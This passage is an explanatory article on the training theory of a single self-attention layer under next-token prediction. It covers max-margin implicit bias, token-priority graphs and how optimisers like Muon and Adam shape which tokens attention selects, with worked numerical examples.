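# What a single self-attention layer learns from next-token prediction

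## What is a self-attention layer, and what does next-token training ask of it?

A language model is a program that reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tokens it has read so far are the context. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and predicts again.

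The standard design for large language models is the transformer, a neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central component is the self-attention layer, which combines information from different places in the context. An earlier draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) shows why a model needs this. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" means the road. A self-attention layer gives each token in the context a weight and mixes the tokens in those proportions.

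The attention weights are computed using matrices that training adjusts, and the training task is only to predict the next token. A large model stacks a dozen to a hundred or so self-attention layers with other components in between, which makes it hard to tell what any one layer has learned. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore ask a narrower question in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*: "What does a single self-attention layer learn from next-token prediction?"

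### The full layer

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of d numbers that represents it. In the original transformer, d was 512. The layer multiplies each embedding by three trained matrices to get three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and a token's value is what it contributes to the mixture. Predicting the next token requires only the query of the last token in the context, which is called the query token.

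The computation then runs as follows. The attention score of context token t is the dot product of the query q with the key k_t, divided by the square root of d_k, the length of those two vectors:

score_t = (q · k_t) / √d_k

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1:

α_t = exp(score_t) / Σ_s exp(score_s)

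The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

output = Σ_t α_t v_t

The division by √d_k matters for everything below. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With their d_k of 64, a typical score would be about 8 in size, and the division reduces it to about 1.

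A prediction head, which is one more matrix, turns the output into a number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The original transformer also has parts that the theory mostly leaves out. It runs eight attention computations in parallel, also called heads, each with its own matrices. A residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output, a normalisation step keeps the vectors in a workable range, and a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. The attention formula itself does not depend on token order, so the model adds a vector that depends on the token's position (a positional encoding) to each embedding.

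Because the attention weights are positive and sum to 1, the attention output is a weighted average of the value vectors. With two context tokens, it lies on the line segment between their value vectors, and with three, it lies inside the triangle they form. The head is linear, so the logits are the same weighted average of the logits each context token would produce alone. Suppose "chicken" alone would give "tired" a logit of 3 and "road" alone would give it −1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a logit of 2, but no weights can give 4. The value matrix and the head therefore fix the range of possible predictions for each context, and the attention weights determine the prediction within that range. In a full transformer, the residual connection and the feed-forward layer can move the result outside this range, but neither can add information from an earlier token that received almost no attention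 weight.

### What the loss rewards

Language models are trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training examples. If "all" follows "so long and thanks for", the model above has a loss of 0.82, and if "that" follows, 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. When the same context is followed by different tokens in different examples, the average loss is lowest if the model gives each token a probability equal to how often it follows that context.

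Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it computes how slightly changing each trained number would affect the loss, then moves all of them in the direction that reduces it.

Attention affects the loss only through the final probabilities, and a model can lower the loss without attending to anything. Unigram prediction assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text, regardless of context. Bigram prediction uses only the last token, so after "thanks" it favours "for", whatever came earlier. An attention layer helps when it uses the earlier tokens to improve on these two predictions.

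### The simplified layer

Most of the theory studies a smaller object. In the form that Li and colleagues use, and that Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, share, the layer is

f(X) = Xᵀ softmax(X W x_last)

Here X is a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the context tokens, x_last is the embedding of the query token, and W is a single query-key matrix, the only part of the formula that gradient descent changes. Reading from right to left, W maps x_last to a new vector, multiplying by X gives one score per context token, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and multiplying by Xᵀ gives the weighted average of the context embeddings.

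The merged W comes from Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*. Merging the query and key matrices doesn't reduce what the layer can express, since they affect the scores only through their product. In the original transformer that product has rank at most 64, so it can respond to at most 64 independent directions among 512, whereas a free W can use them all. Tarzanagh and colleagues also showed that training W as a single matrix favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), while training the two factors separately favours a small nuclear norm of their product (the sum of its singular values), which tends to produce low rank. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) finds the same difference for gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. Real transformers train the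 two matrices separately, as that paper notes, so theorems about W describe a close variant of the layer that engineers train.

The simplified layer has an identity value matrix, so its output is a mixture of the input tokens' own embeddings. It lacks the step that lets the full layer attend to "thanks" and use that token's value vector to raise the probability of "for".

The fixed head restricts the model further. Li and colleagues choose a head in which each token's row has a dot product of 1 with that token's embedding and 0 with every other token's embedding. Applied to the blend, the head returns each token's share, so a token's probability is the total attention weight on its occurrences in the context, and no second softmax is needed. The model can therefore only copy tokens from the context, and it gives every other token probability zero. This means the theory only applies when the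 correct next token already appears in the context, which is not the case for much ordinary text.

This head also requires at least as many embedding dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues' English–German model had 512 dimensions for about 37,000 tokens, so its embeddings could not all be perpendicular, and changing W to raise one token's score will also change the scores of others. In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume perpendicular embeddings of length 1, arguing that random vectors in high dimensions are often nearly perpendicular. That may be good enough for two tokens, but it is less clear that it is good enough for tens of thousands at once.

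The head is fixed because a sufficiently flexible head could bring the training loss to zero by itself, as Tarzanagh and colleagues note, and the result would reveal nothing about attention. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the value matrix fixed for much the same reason. But in a real model all the parameters train together, and according to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), it is still unclear how best to separate the training of attention from that of the output layer in theoretical work.

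Some studies keep some of these parts. Wu and colleagues keep a trainable output matrix and the second softmax. In their data every token has one fixed partner, and attention has to find the context token whose partner comes next. The output matrix and softmax then limit how confident the model can be. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a logit lead of 5 for the partner, the partner's probability is only about 0.13 even if attention puts all its weight on the right token. With a lead of 10, it is about 0.96.

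Without positional encodings, the only information about word order the layer can use is which token comes last, so shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the output. Repetition still matters, because two copies of a token receive equal scores and together have twice the weight of one. This restriction is common in the literature. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) lists it among the assumptions of a 2023 analysis, along with long inputs and a decoder layer that learns faster than attention. Ildiz and colleagues start without positions and later restore them as a factor that rescales each token's probability according to its position.

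The simplified layer also has a single attention head, with no residual connection, normalisation or feed-forward layer. Without the residual connection, the query token's own embedding reaches the prediction head only if attention gives it weight. Li and colleagues leave multiple heads, multiple layers and the feed-forward layer to future work.

W is easy to interpret when the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, because it then amounts to a table with one score for each pair of query token and context token. The difference between two context tokens' scores depends only on those two tokens and the query token. An ordering that training establishes in one context therefore holds in every other context with the same query token.

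### One formula for selecting and for averaging

If a context has three different tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying W by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant, and the table shows how the weights change. Its last two columns give the loss in Li and colleagues' set-up, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the attention weight on the correct token.

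| Scores | Attention weights | Loss if the first token is correct | Loss if the second token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

The formula and the ranking of the tokens are the same in every row. The layer averages over the context when the scores are small and concentrates on one token when they are large. At W = 0, where Wu and colleagues start training the attention, all scores are equal and the layer takes an exact average over the positions. The last column shows that a layer concentrating on the first token does very well if that token always comes next, but badly if the second sometimes does.

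At the bottom of the table, the softmax is close to saturation, where the weights are almost 0 or 1 and hardly respond to further changes in the scores. A weight would reach exactly 1 only if the score gaps were infinite, so W must keep growing for the layer to move ever closer to picking one token.

Saturation also slows learning. In the simplified layer, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's score is that token's weight. For the correct token, if it occurs once, the slope is its weight minus 1. When the first token is correct, the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09 in the middle row and −0.007, 0.007 and 0.00005 in the last, where the largest is about fifty times smaller. These small slopes do no harm, because the selection is already right. If the second token is correct instead, the last row's slopes for the first two tokens are close to 1 in size, and gradient descent corrects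 the mistake quickly. In the full layer, the error signal passes back through the head and then through the saturated attention weights, so very little of it reaches the scores even when the selection is wrong. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would cause this problem, and introduced the division by √d_k to counteract it.

A layer can also select and average within one context. Scores of 11, 10 and 0 give weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00001, so the third token contributes almost nothing and the gap of 1 between the other two scores determines how those tokens are mixed. The layer's behavior therefore depends on the score gaps that the trained W produces, and there are three candidate descriptions of the result of training.

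One candidate description is hard retrieval, in which almost all the weight goes to a selected set of tokens and almost none to the rest. Another is soft averaging, in which the weight is spread over much or all of the context and the prediction reflects its overall make-up. The third is automaton-like selection. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for what it does in each. Here the query token acts as the state, and its fixed priority order determines which context tokens the layer keeps. Li and colleagues use "automaton" for a two-step procedure: hard retrieval, then "soft composition", the weighted mixing of the tokens that were kept. The descriptions overlap, and a layer could fit one for some query tokens and another for others.

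Researchers study one layer alone because they can analyse its training exactly. In a deep network, the second layer receives the first layer's output, which changes with every training step, whereas the simplified layer receives fixed embeddings. One layer is also enough for some data. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) trains on sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one, and a single attention block can capture that dependence.

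The simplifications also make the loss convex in W. Without positions, copies of the same token share one score, so the loss on a training example is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, minus the score of the correct token, minus a constant that depends on how often that token occurs. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and the scores are linear in W, so the loss is convex in W. Li and colleagues prove this, and Ildiz and colleagues rely on it. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a theorem can state where gradient descent leads from any starting point. With a more general head, this guarantee no longer holds, and in Li and colleagues' experiments gradient descent settles on solutions that are only locally optimal.

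## Why does gradient descent make attention select some tokens and drop the rest?

The effect already appears in a single training context with two tokens, one of them the correct next token. Let d be the correct token's attention score minus the other token's score. In the simplified layer the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's weight, so for two tokens

weight on the correct token = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

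loss = log(1 + e^(−d))

The slope of this loss with respect to d is −1/(1 + e^d), which is minus the attention weight on the wrong token. The softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so the slope is always negative. Every step of gradient descent therefore increases d, and no finite d minimises the loss.

The growth is slow, as gradient flow shows. Gradient flow is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, so that training time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, d grows at the rate 2/(1 + e^d), where the 2 is the squared distance between the two embeddings. Starting from d = 0, this gives

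e^d + d = 1 + 2t

Once d is larger than a few units, e^d is much larger than the linear term d, so d is roughly log(2t) and the weight on the wrong token is roughly 1/(2t).

| Score gap d | Training time t | Weight on the wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 76 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 11,018 | 0.000045 |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 0.0000003 |

Near the bottom of the table, widening the gap by another 5 units takes about 150 times as long as the previous 5 units took. Halving the attention left on the wrong token requires doubling the total training time. The selection therefore becomes sharp, but the wrong token still gets some attention after any finite amount of training.

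In this example, every update to W is a multiple of the same matrix, (x_correct − x_wrong) x_lastᵀ. The component of W along this matrix grows like log t, while the rest of W stays at its initial value and becomes a smaller share of the total. W therefore grows without limit, but its direction (W divided by its norm) converges to the direction of this matrix.

This holds only if nothing limits the size of W. Engineers often add weight decay, which in its simplest form penalizes large weights. With a penalty of 0.005 times the squared Frobenius norm of W, the gap in this example stops growing at about 3.9, and the wrong token keeps 2% of the attention. The theorems below concern training without a penalty, or the limit as a constraint on the size of W disappears.

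### Logistic regression and the maximum margin

The function log(1 + e^(−d)) is also the loss of logistic regression, a standard method that sorts data points into two classes using a weighted sum of their features. A data set is separable if some choice of weights puts every point on the correct side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on such data the weight vector after t steps of gradient descent is

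w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest vector for which ŵ · x_n ≥ 1 for every data point x_n, once the signs of the points are flipped where necessary so that a correct answer is always positive. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, so the direction of w(t) approaches the direction of ŵ. The loss has no margin term, so this is an implicit bias, a tendency of the training algorithm to reach one particular solution among many that fit the data.

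When the weights are large, a point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its weighted sum m, as about e^(−m). If two points have sums of 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. Late in training, the updates therefore come almost entirely from the points closest to the boundary, called support vectors, and eventually outweigh the starting weights. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction built up from these updates satisfies the conditions that define the max-margin solution.

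The direction of the weights converges far more slowly than the loss. For almost all data sets, the distance between this direction and its limit shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the bound on the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the bound on the error in direction. The weights can therefore keep changing direction long after the loss is tiny.

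If every context consists of two different tokens, training W in the simplified attention layer is logistic regression. Each context supplies one data point, the matrix (x_correct − x_wrong) x_lastᵀ. W then converges in direction to the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm among those that give each correct token a score at least 1 higher than the wrong token in the same context. Longer contexts and other prediction heads need a separate proof.

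### Attention as a support vector machine

A support vector machine is a classifier that uses the max-margin solution. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2023) connect it to attention. Both study classification, not next-token prediction. Each training sequence has a label of 1 or −1, and in the main theorems a fixed linear head turns the attention output into one number, whose sign is the predicted label. The first paper trains a single vector as the query and shows that training a matrix instead gives equivalent steps. The second trains the query-key matrix W and also the separate key and query matrices.

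Each token in a sequence has a usefulness, which is the label multiplied by the number the head would return for that token alone. (The papers call this the token's score, but it is unrelated to the attention score.) Attention outputs a weighted average, so the label times the model's output is the weighted average of the tokens' usefulness. The loss falls as this average rises, and the average is highest when all the weight is on the most useful token. As in the two-token example, the layer can reach that point only in the limit of infinite W. The candidate for the limiting direction is the solution of

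minimise ‖W‖_F subject to (x_best − x_other)ᵀ W z ≥ 1

where z is the query token, x_best is the most useful token of a sequence, and the constraint applies to every other token in every training sequence. An ordinary support vector machine separates examples of one class from examples of the other. This one separates the best token from the rest within each sequence.

The problem has a solution only if one matrix can satisfy all the constraints. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* shows that such a matrix exists for almost all data sets if the embedding dimension is at least the number of training sequences and at least the sequence length minus 1. Language models don't meet this condition because they have far more training sequences than dimensions, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. It covers even data in which every token in every sequence is a new vector. Li and colleagues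 show that, in their next-token version of the problem, the number of sequences doesn't matter if the vocabulary is fixed and its embeddings are linearly independent.

### Local and global solutions

In logistic regression, gradient descent reaches the max-margin direction from any starting point, but this is not guaranteed in general for attention with a classification head. Suppose a sequence has two tokens and the more useful one has attention weight p. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1. Gradient descent therefore barely corrects a layer that has almost fully selected the wrong token.

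With three tokens, gradient descent can permanently select one that isn't the most useful. Suppose most of the attention is on a token with usefulness 1. A second token has usefulness 0 and scores 10 lower than the first, and a third has usefulness 5 and scores 20 lower than the first. The second and third tokens' attention weights are about 0.000045 and 0.000000002. The second token lowers the average usefulness by 0.000045, while the third raises it by only 0.000000008. Gradient descent therefore mostly reduces the second token's weight, and it does so by enlarging W, which shrinks the third token's weight even faster.

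Both papers call the selected token in such a case locally optimal, meaning that it is more useful than its closest rivals, the tokens whose constraints hold with equality in the max-margin problem. They prove that if W starts large enough and close enough to the max-margin direction for a set of locally optimal tokens, gradient descent converges to that direction. So in these theorems a max-margin problem always describes the final state, but the starting point can determine which tokens that problem separates from the rest.

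Convergence to the globally best tokens requires stronger conditions. *Max-Margin Token Selection* proves it for a single training sequence in which all tokens except the best are equally useful. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* allows many sequences, but requires a large first gradient step from zero that already ranks the best tokens first, and assumes that later steps preserve this ranking by a fixed margin. In the same paper's experiments, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as the embedding dimension grew. These experiments used 500 random data sets per dimension, each with five sequences of five tokens. The paper proves only that if every rival token is exactly at the margin, which becomes more common in high dimensions, the loss has no stationary points and W grows without limit. It remains a conjecture that gradient descent then also finds the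 global direction.

The predicted link between growing weights and sharper attention also appears in a full network. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Attention was spread over the patches at first, then concentrated on a few as the norm of the last layer's query-key matrix rose. This agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation in one image classifier, and the theorems do not directly apply to a network with many layers and a trainable head.

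Li and colleagues extend the max-margin result to next-token prediction, where a graph built from the training data determines which tokens attention selects. Their loss is convex with the fixed copying head, so the local solutions described here do not arise.

### Why separate key and query matrices give a different solution

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm is the sum of these values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7 and a Frobenius norm of 5. A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5 has a value of 5 for both norms.

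If W itself is trained, keeping the weights small means keeping the Frobenius norm of W small. If W is the product of separately trained key and query matrices, it means keeping the entries of those two matrices small. A singular value σ of W is then the product of a factor k from the key matrix and a factor q from the query matrix. With kq = σ, the sum k² + q² is smallest when both factors equal √σ, which makes it 2σ. Adding this up over all the singular values gives twice the nuclear norm of W. Keeping the key and query entries small therefore tends to leave W with few nonzero singular values, which means it has low rank.

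Tarzanagh and colleagues prove this for the regularisation path, which is the sequence of best solutions found as the limit on the size of the weights is raised. For gradient descent on separate matrices, they show experimentally that the product aligns with the nuclear-norm solution. The path is only a proxy for training, because it consists of the best solution at every size, whereas gradient descent can converge to a local one. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* partly addresses this limitation with a result for gradient flow.

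### How the optimiser changes speed and direction

Plain gradient descent slows down because its steps shrink along with the gradient. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has the same size. In the two-token example, each step of length 0.1 raises the score gap by about 0.14, so the gap reaches 10 after 71 steps. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about 110,000 steps.

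*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves a general version of this for classification with a fixed head. The norm of W grows in proportion to the number of steps t, the distance between W's direction and the max-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4), and the attention weight outside the best token shrinks exponentially. Convergence is global, meaning that it happens from any initial direction, provided that W starts small. The proof requires two assumptions about the data. Tokens from different sequences must be nearly perpendicular, apart from the best tokens of sequences with the same label, and all tokens except the best must be equally useful within a sequence. The second assumption rules out the trap described above, since none of the other tokens can be better than another. Under the same conditions,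 plain gradient descent also converges globally. If the head trains at the same time, the proven rate for W drops to 1/log t.

Whether normalised steps train faster in practice depends on the task. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier transformer for text, on two text classification data sets, normalised steps reduced the training loss much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but they were slower on image data sets.

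The choice of optimiser affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan (2024), in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent*, study a family of algorithms in which a number p greater than 1 sets how the gradient changes each entry of W. Ordinary gradient descent is the case p = 2. The algorithm with a given p, if started suitably, converges to the max-margin solution that minimises the sum of the p-th powers of the entries' absolute values.

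Suppose a context contains the correct token and two others, and each embedding is a separate coordinate direction, so that W is a table of scores. The correct token's score must exceed each of the others by 1. With p = 2, the scores with the smallest p-norm are 0.67 for the correct token and −0.33 for each of the others. With p = 1.1 they are 0.999 and −0.001, so nearly all of the difference comes from raising one entry. With p = 3 they are 0.59 and −0.41. The three tables give the same attention weights in this context, but can give different weights in a context that includes a token from elsewhere. Julistiono and colleagues prove a logarithmic rate, which is much slower than t^(−3/4) but doesn't require nearly perpendicular tokens.

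### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that engineers have used to train large language models. It keeps a running average of the gradients, called momentum, replaces every nonzero singular value of that average with 1, and takes a step along the resulting matrix. Muon therefore moves equally far in all the directions the average contains, whereas gradient descent moves farthest in the directions where the gradient is largest.

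Muon corresponds to the spectral norm, which measures a matrix's size by its largest singular value. For a query-key matrix W, this is the largest factor by which W can amplify a change in the query token's embedding.

An example shows how the choice of norm affects attention. Take three tokens a, b and c with perpendicular embeddings of length 1, and two training contexts, "a b" and "a c", both followed by a. The query token is b in the first context and c in the second, so W must score a above b in the first and above c in the second. For each norm, the table gives the smallest W that does this by a margin of 1.

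| Norm | Scores of a, b, c with query b | Scores of a, b, c with query c | Lead of a over c with query b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 0.50, −0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nuclear | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.00 |
| Spectral | 0.42, −0.58, 0.15 | 0.42, 0.15, −0.58 | 0.27 |

If W starts at zero, gradient descent moves along the Frobenius solution from its first step, and Muon moves along the spectral one. The Frobenius, spectral and nuclear solutions all rank the tokens in the training contexts correctly and with the same lead. They differ in a new context such as "a c b", where the query b appears with c for the first time. The nuclear solution uses the same scores for both queries, so the low score that c received under one query also applies under the other. The spectral solution makes the two sets of scores perpendicular, and a has only a small lead over c. The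 training data alone therefore do not determine how sharply the layer selects in new contexts.

Wu and colleagues analyse Muon on next-token prediction itself. The correct context token is again the one whose fixed partner comes next. In the first of two training phases, Muon trains only the output matrix, on single-token contexts. Attention has only one token to weight, so the model learns just each token's partner. The partner's logit exceeds every other logit by exactly the sum of the step sizes so far. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens and step sizes of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, the model gives the right partner a probability of about 0.71 after 10 steps and 0.97 after 20.

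In the second phase, the output matrix stays fixed and Muon trains the query-key matrix on full contexts, starting from zero. The analysis makes three assumptions about these contexts:

1. Every context contains its correct token.
2. The correct token occurs at least as often as any other token in the context.
3. One matrix exists that gives the correct token a higher score than every other token in all the training contexts at once.

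The second assumption ensures that at the start, when W is zero, the correct token gets at least as much total attention as any other token. Ordinary text often violates this, because words such as "the" occur many times in a passage and the word that matters for the prediction may occur only once. The third assumption excludes contradictions, in which a ranks above b in one context and below it in another with the same query token. Under these assumptions, complete selection is the right answer for every context.

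If the first phase is long enough and the initial step size of the second is small enough, the smallest score gap divided by the spectral norm of W approaches its maximum. After t steps, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(1 + log t) / √t

This expression is about 0.10 after 10,000 steps and 0.015 after a million. The training loss approaches the level set by the first phase, and the gap between them shrinks roughly as e^(−C√t) for some constant C. The theorem covers the size of the margin but doesn't establish that the direction of W converges, since several matrices can share the best spectral margin.

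Wu and colleagues also prove that Adam, the standard adaptive optimiser, converges to the Frobenius solution in the same two-phase setting, with a shortfall of order 1/log t for most of the step-size schedules they consider. This seems to conflict with Soudry and colleagues, who say that Adam changes the implicit bias of gradient descent. A likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues hold fixed the small constant ε that Adam adds to the denominator of each update. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

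The learned scores also support predictions in contexts that did not occur in training. Suppose that, with the query token q, the model learns from one training context to score a higher than b, and from another to score b higher than c. Then a also scores higher than c, even if no training context contained both. Wu and colleagues prove that if such chains connect the correct token to every other token in a new context, the probability of the right continuation approaches the highest value that the fixed output matrix allows. All the links in a chain must come from contexts with the same query token. The guarantee does not cover the context "a c b" in the example above, because c never appeared with the query b.

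The experiments compare Muon and Adam on synthetic data with 64 tokens, 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 training contexts of up to 26 tokens. Over ten runs of 20,000 steps, Muon ended closer to the best spectral margin and Adam closer to the best Frobenius margin. Each also ended closer in direction to its own solution. A second experiment varied how quickly the step size shrinks. After 8,000 steps, shrinking it as 1/√t gave the smallest shortfall for all three initial step sizes, in agreement with the theory. With an initial step size of 0.5, the shortfall was 0.076 for 1/√t, 0.086 for the slower t^(−1/4) schedule and 0.123 for the faster 1/t schedule. However, these were single runs, and the best schedule changed with the number of steps. The proofs require exact singular values and gradients computed on the whole data set, but engineers run Muon with approximate singular values and small batches.

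## Which tokens does the layer select, and how does it mix them?

The max-margin argument assumes that each context has one correct next token, but in real text the same words often precede different continuations. A token that is correct in one example may therefore be incorrect in another. Li and colleagues handle these conflicts by summarising the training data as graphs that show which tokens the trained layer ignores and which it mixes.

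### The token-priority graph

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, called edges. Li and colleagues build one for each query token, with vocabulary tokens as the nodes:

1. Collect all the training contexts that end in the query token.
2. For each of these contexts, draw an edge from the token that came next to every token in the context.

An edge from A to B means that A came next at least once while B was also available. The graph doesn't show how often this happened.

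Take a context (A, B, C), whose query token is C, and suppose it occurs four times in the training data. A comes next three times and B once. The examples with A give edges from A to B and from A to C. The example with B gives edges from B to A and from B to C. (A token's edge to itself has no effect.)

A strongly connected component is a maximal set of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other along the edges. A and B form one here because edges run between them in both directions. C is a component by itself because no edge leads from it to another token. Two tokens tie if paths lead both ways between them, and one has strict priority over the other if a path leads from it to the other but not back. So A and B tie, and both have strict priority over C.

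Two tokens can also tie through other tokens. If A comes next after a context containing B, B after one containing D, and D after one containing A, all three tie even though no pair has edges in both directions. Some pairs are neither ranked nor tied. If A always came next after (A, B, C), for example, no path would connect B and C. Li and colleagues overlook this case when they state that any two tokens in a graph are either ranked or tied.

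The query token is at the bottom of its own graph unless it sometimes follows itself, as in "had had". Every context used to build the graph contains the query token, so every token that follows one of these contexts has an edge to it.

### The selecting part of the weights

The graphs supply the constraints for a max-margin problem, which Li and colleagues call Graph-SVM:

minimise ‖W‖_F, subject to, for every query token k,

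(e_i − e_j)ᵀ W e_k ≥ 1 if i has strict priority over j

(e_i − e_j)ᵀ W e_k = 0 if i and j tie

Here e_i is the embedding of token i, and e_iᵀ W e_k is its attention score when the query token is k. The inequality also appears in the classification theorems. The equality constraint, which is new, ensures that tied tokens have equal scores under the solution, W_svm.

A solution exists whenever the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Treating each component as a single node gives a graph with no cycles, so its nodes can be numbered with every edge running from a higher number to a lower one. Using those numbers as scores satisfies every constraint. Because the embeddings are linearly independent, any table of scores, including this one, can be produced by some W.

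In the A-B-C example, let the embeddings be orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1). A and B must have the same score a, and in the smallest solution C's score is exactly 1 lower, a − 1. The sum of squares 2a² + (a − 1)² is smallest at a = 1/3, so the scores of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3.

If W were just a large multiple of this solution, A and B would each get half the attention. That wouldn't minimise the loss, because A came next three times as often as B.

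### The mixing part

Li and colleagues define the cyclic subspace as the set of all sums of multiples of the matrices (e_i − e_j)e_kᵀ, where i and j tie under the query token k. Adding (e_i − e_j)e_kᵀ to W raises i's score relative to j's under that query. W_svm is perpendicular to this subspace because it gives tied tokens equal scores. The part of W perpendicular to the subspace also gives every token in a component the same score, so it can't affect how the layer divides attention among them.

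The part of W inside the cyclic subspace settles at a finite matrix, W_fin. To find it, delete from each training context all the tokens that rank strictly below the one that came next, and minimise the loss on what remains. In the example this leaves (A, B). If g is A's score minus B's, the average loss is

¾ log(1 + e^(−g)) + ¼ log(1 + e^g)

The loss is lowest when A's weight, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), equals ¾. Then g = ln 3, or about 1.10, so W_fin contributes scores of 0.55, −0.55 and 0.

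This gap can't grow forever, because the loss on the one example in which B came next would grow with it. The same is true in longer cycles. If the gap between two tied tokens grew without limit, then somewhere along the cycle a token that came next would fall ever further behind another token in its context, and the loss on that example would also grow without limit. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate players from match results, uses the same calculation. The best-fitting difference between two players' ratings is infinite if one has won every match between them, but finite if the other has won even once.

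### The theorem

Li and colleagues' main theorem describes gradient descent on the log loss with the fixed copying head, on data in which the next token always occurs in the context. Starting from any W, with a sufficiently small constant step size, three things happen:

1. The norm of W grows without limit.
2. The direction of W approaches the direction of W_svm.
3. The part of W in the cyclic subspace approaches W_fin.

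Put together,

W ≈ R · W_svm + W_fin

where the multiplier R keeps growing. Li and colleagues call the effect of the growing term hard retrieval and the effect of the finite term soft composition. The approximation leaves out some remainders, such as parts of the starting matrix that no training example touches, but these become negligible beside R and don't change the limiting weights in the training contexts.

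W grows only if the data contain at least one strict priority. The published theorem states this condition only for the convergence of the direction, but the proof of growth also depends on it. If every token ties with every other, W_svm is zero, W stays finite and the layer discards no tokens.

The table shows the A-B-C example as R increases, with the finite part already at its limit. The last column gives the correlation between W and W_svm, which is the cosine of the angle between them.

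| R | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Correlation of W with W_svm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 | 0.174 | 0.302 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.236 | 0.055 | 0.903 |
| 5 | 0.748 | 0.249 | 0.003 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.00002 | 0.996 |

The weights tend to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which are the frequencies in the data. The theorem gives no convergence rate, but we can calculate one in this small case. Under gradient flow from W = 0, R reaches 5 at a training time of about 230 and 10 at about 34,000. The weight on C shrinks roughly as 2/(3t), and the error in the A-B gap shrinks at a similar rate. The weights are therefore close to their limits long before the direction of W settles.

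### What this implies for new contexts

The layer retrieves the highest-priority component in the context. Given (B, C), it puts nearly all its weight on B, although B never occurred without A in training. Each occurrence of a token counts separately, so in (A, B, B, C), A gets a weight of 0.6 and the two Bs together get 0.4.

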